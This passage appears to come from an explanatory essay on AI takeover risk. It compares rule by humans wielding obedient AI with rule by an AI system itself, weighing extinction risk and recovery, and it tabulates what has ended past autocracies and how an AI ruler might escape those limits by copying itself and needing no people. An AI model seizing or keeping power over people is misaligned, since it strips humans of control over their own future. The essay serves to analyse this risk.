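People who used AI to seize power would probably reward their supporters and might persecute opponents or minorities. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, partly because its leaders saw enemies everywhere. An AI system that was indifferent to people would neither hate nor favour any group, so its makers could starve along with everyone else. Human rulers are less likely than such a system to cause human extinction, on purpose or by neglect, because they need air, food and a habitable planet themselves.

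Extinction is the only outcome certain to be permanent. Survivors can recover from a great deal. Cambodia has more than twice as many people today as in 1975, and most of the East Germans whom the Stasi spied on outlived it. Incapacitated people might recover if they got their land and energy supplies back, but they would have very little to fight with. Disenfranchised people who were still healthy and educated would have a better chance, at least while some of them remembered how to run things.

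Whether either kind of rule could last indefinitely depends on whether it could escape what has ended earlier ones.

| What has ended autocracies | A ruler with obedient AI | An AI system that rules |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Still a danger | Copies can outlast any machine |
| Soldiers and officials who refuse orders | Little danger if AI does their work | No danger once it needs no people |
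| Foreign enemies | A danger unless the ruler controls every country | A danger unless it has no rivals |
| Change from within | Heirs may want something else | Updates or errors may alter its goals |

A ruler with obedient AI could order it to enforce his wishes after his death. If it did, people would still be governed by his goals, and no heir could change them. Without such AI, an heir can abandon a ruler's plans. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain from 1939, chose Juan Carlos to succeed him and preserve his system. After Franco died in November 1975, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle that system instead, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

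An AI system could keep its goals longer than any family or party has, but it would still have to maintain its hardware, defeat new rivals and copy itself without serious mistakes. Nobody knows whether a system could do this for thousands of years. Even a century of control would cover the whole lives of most people born under it.
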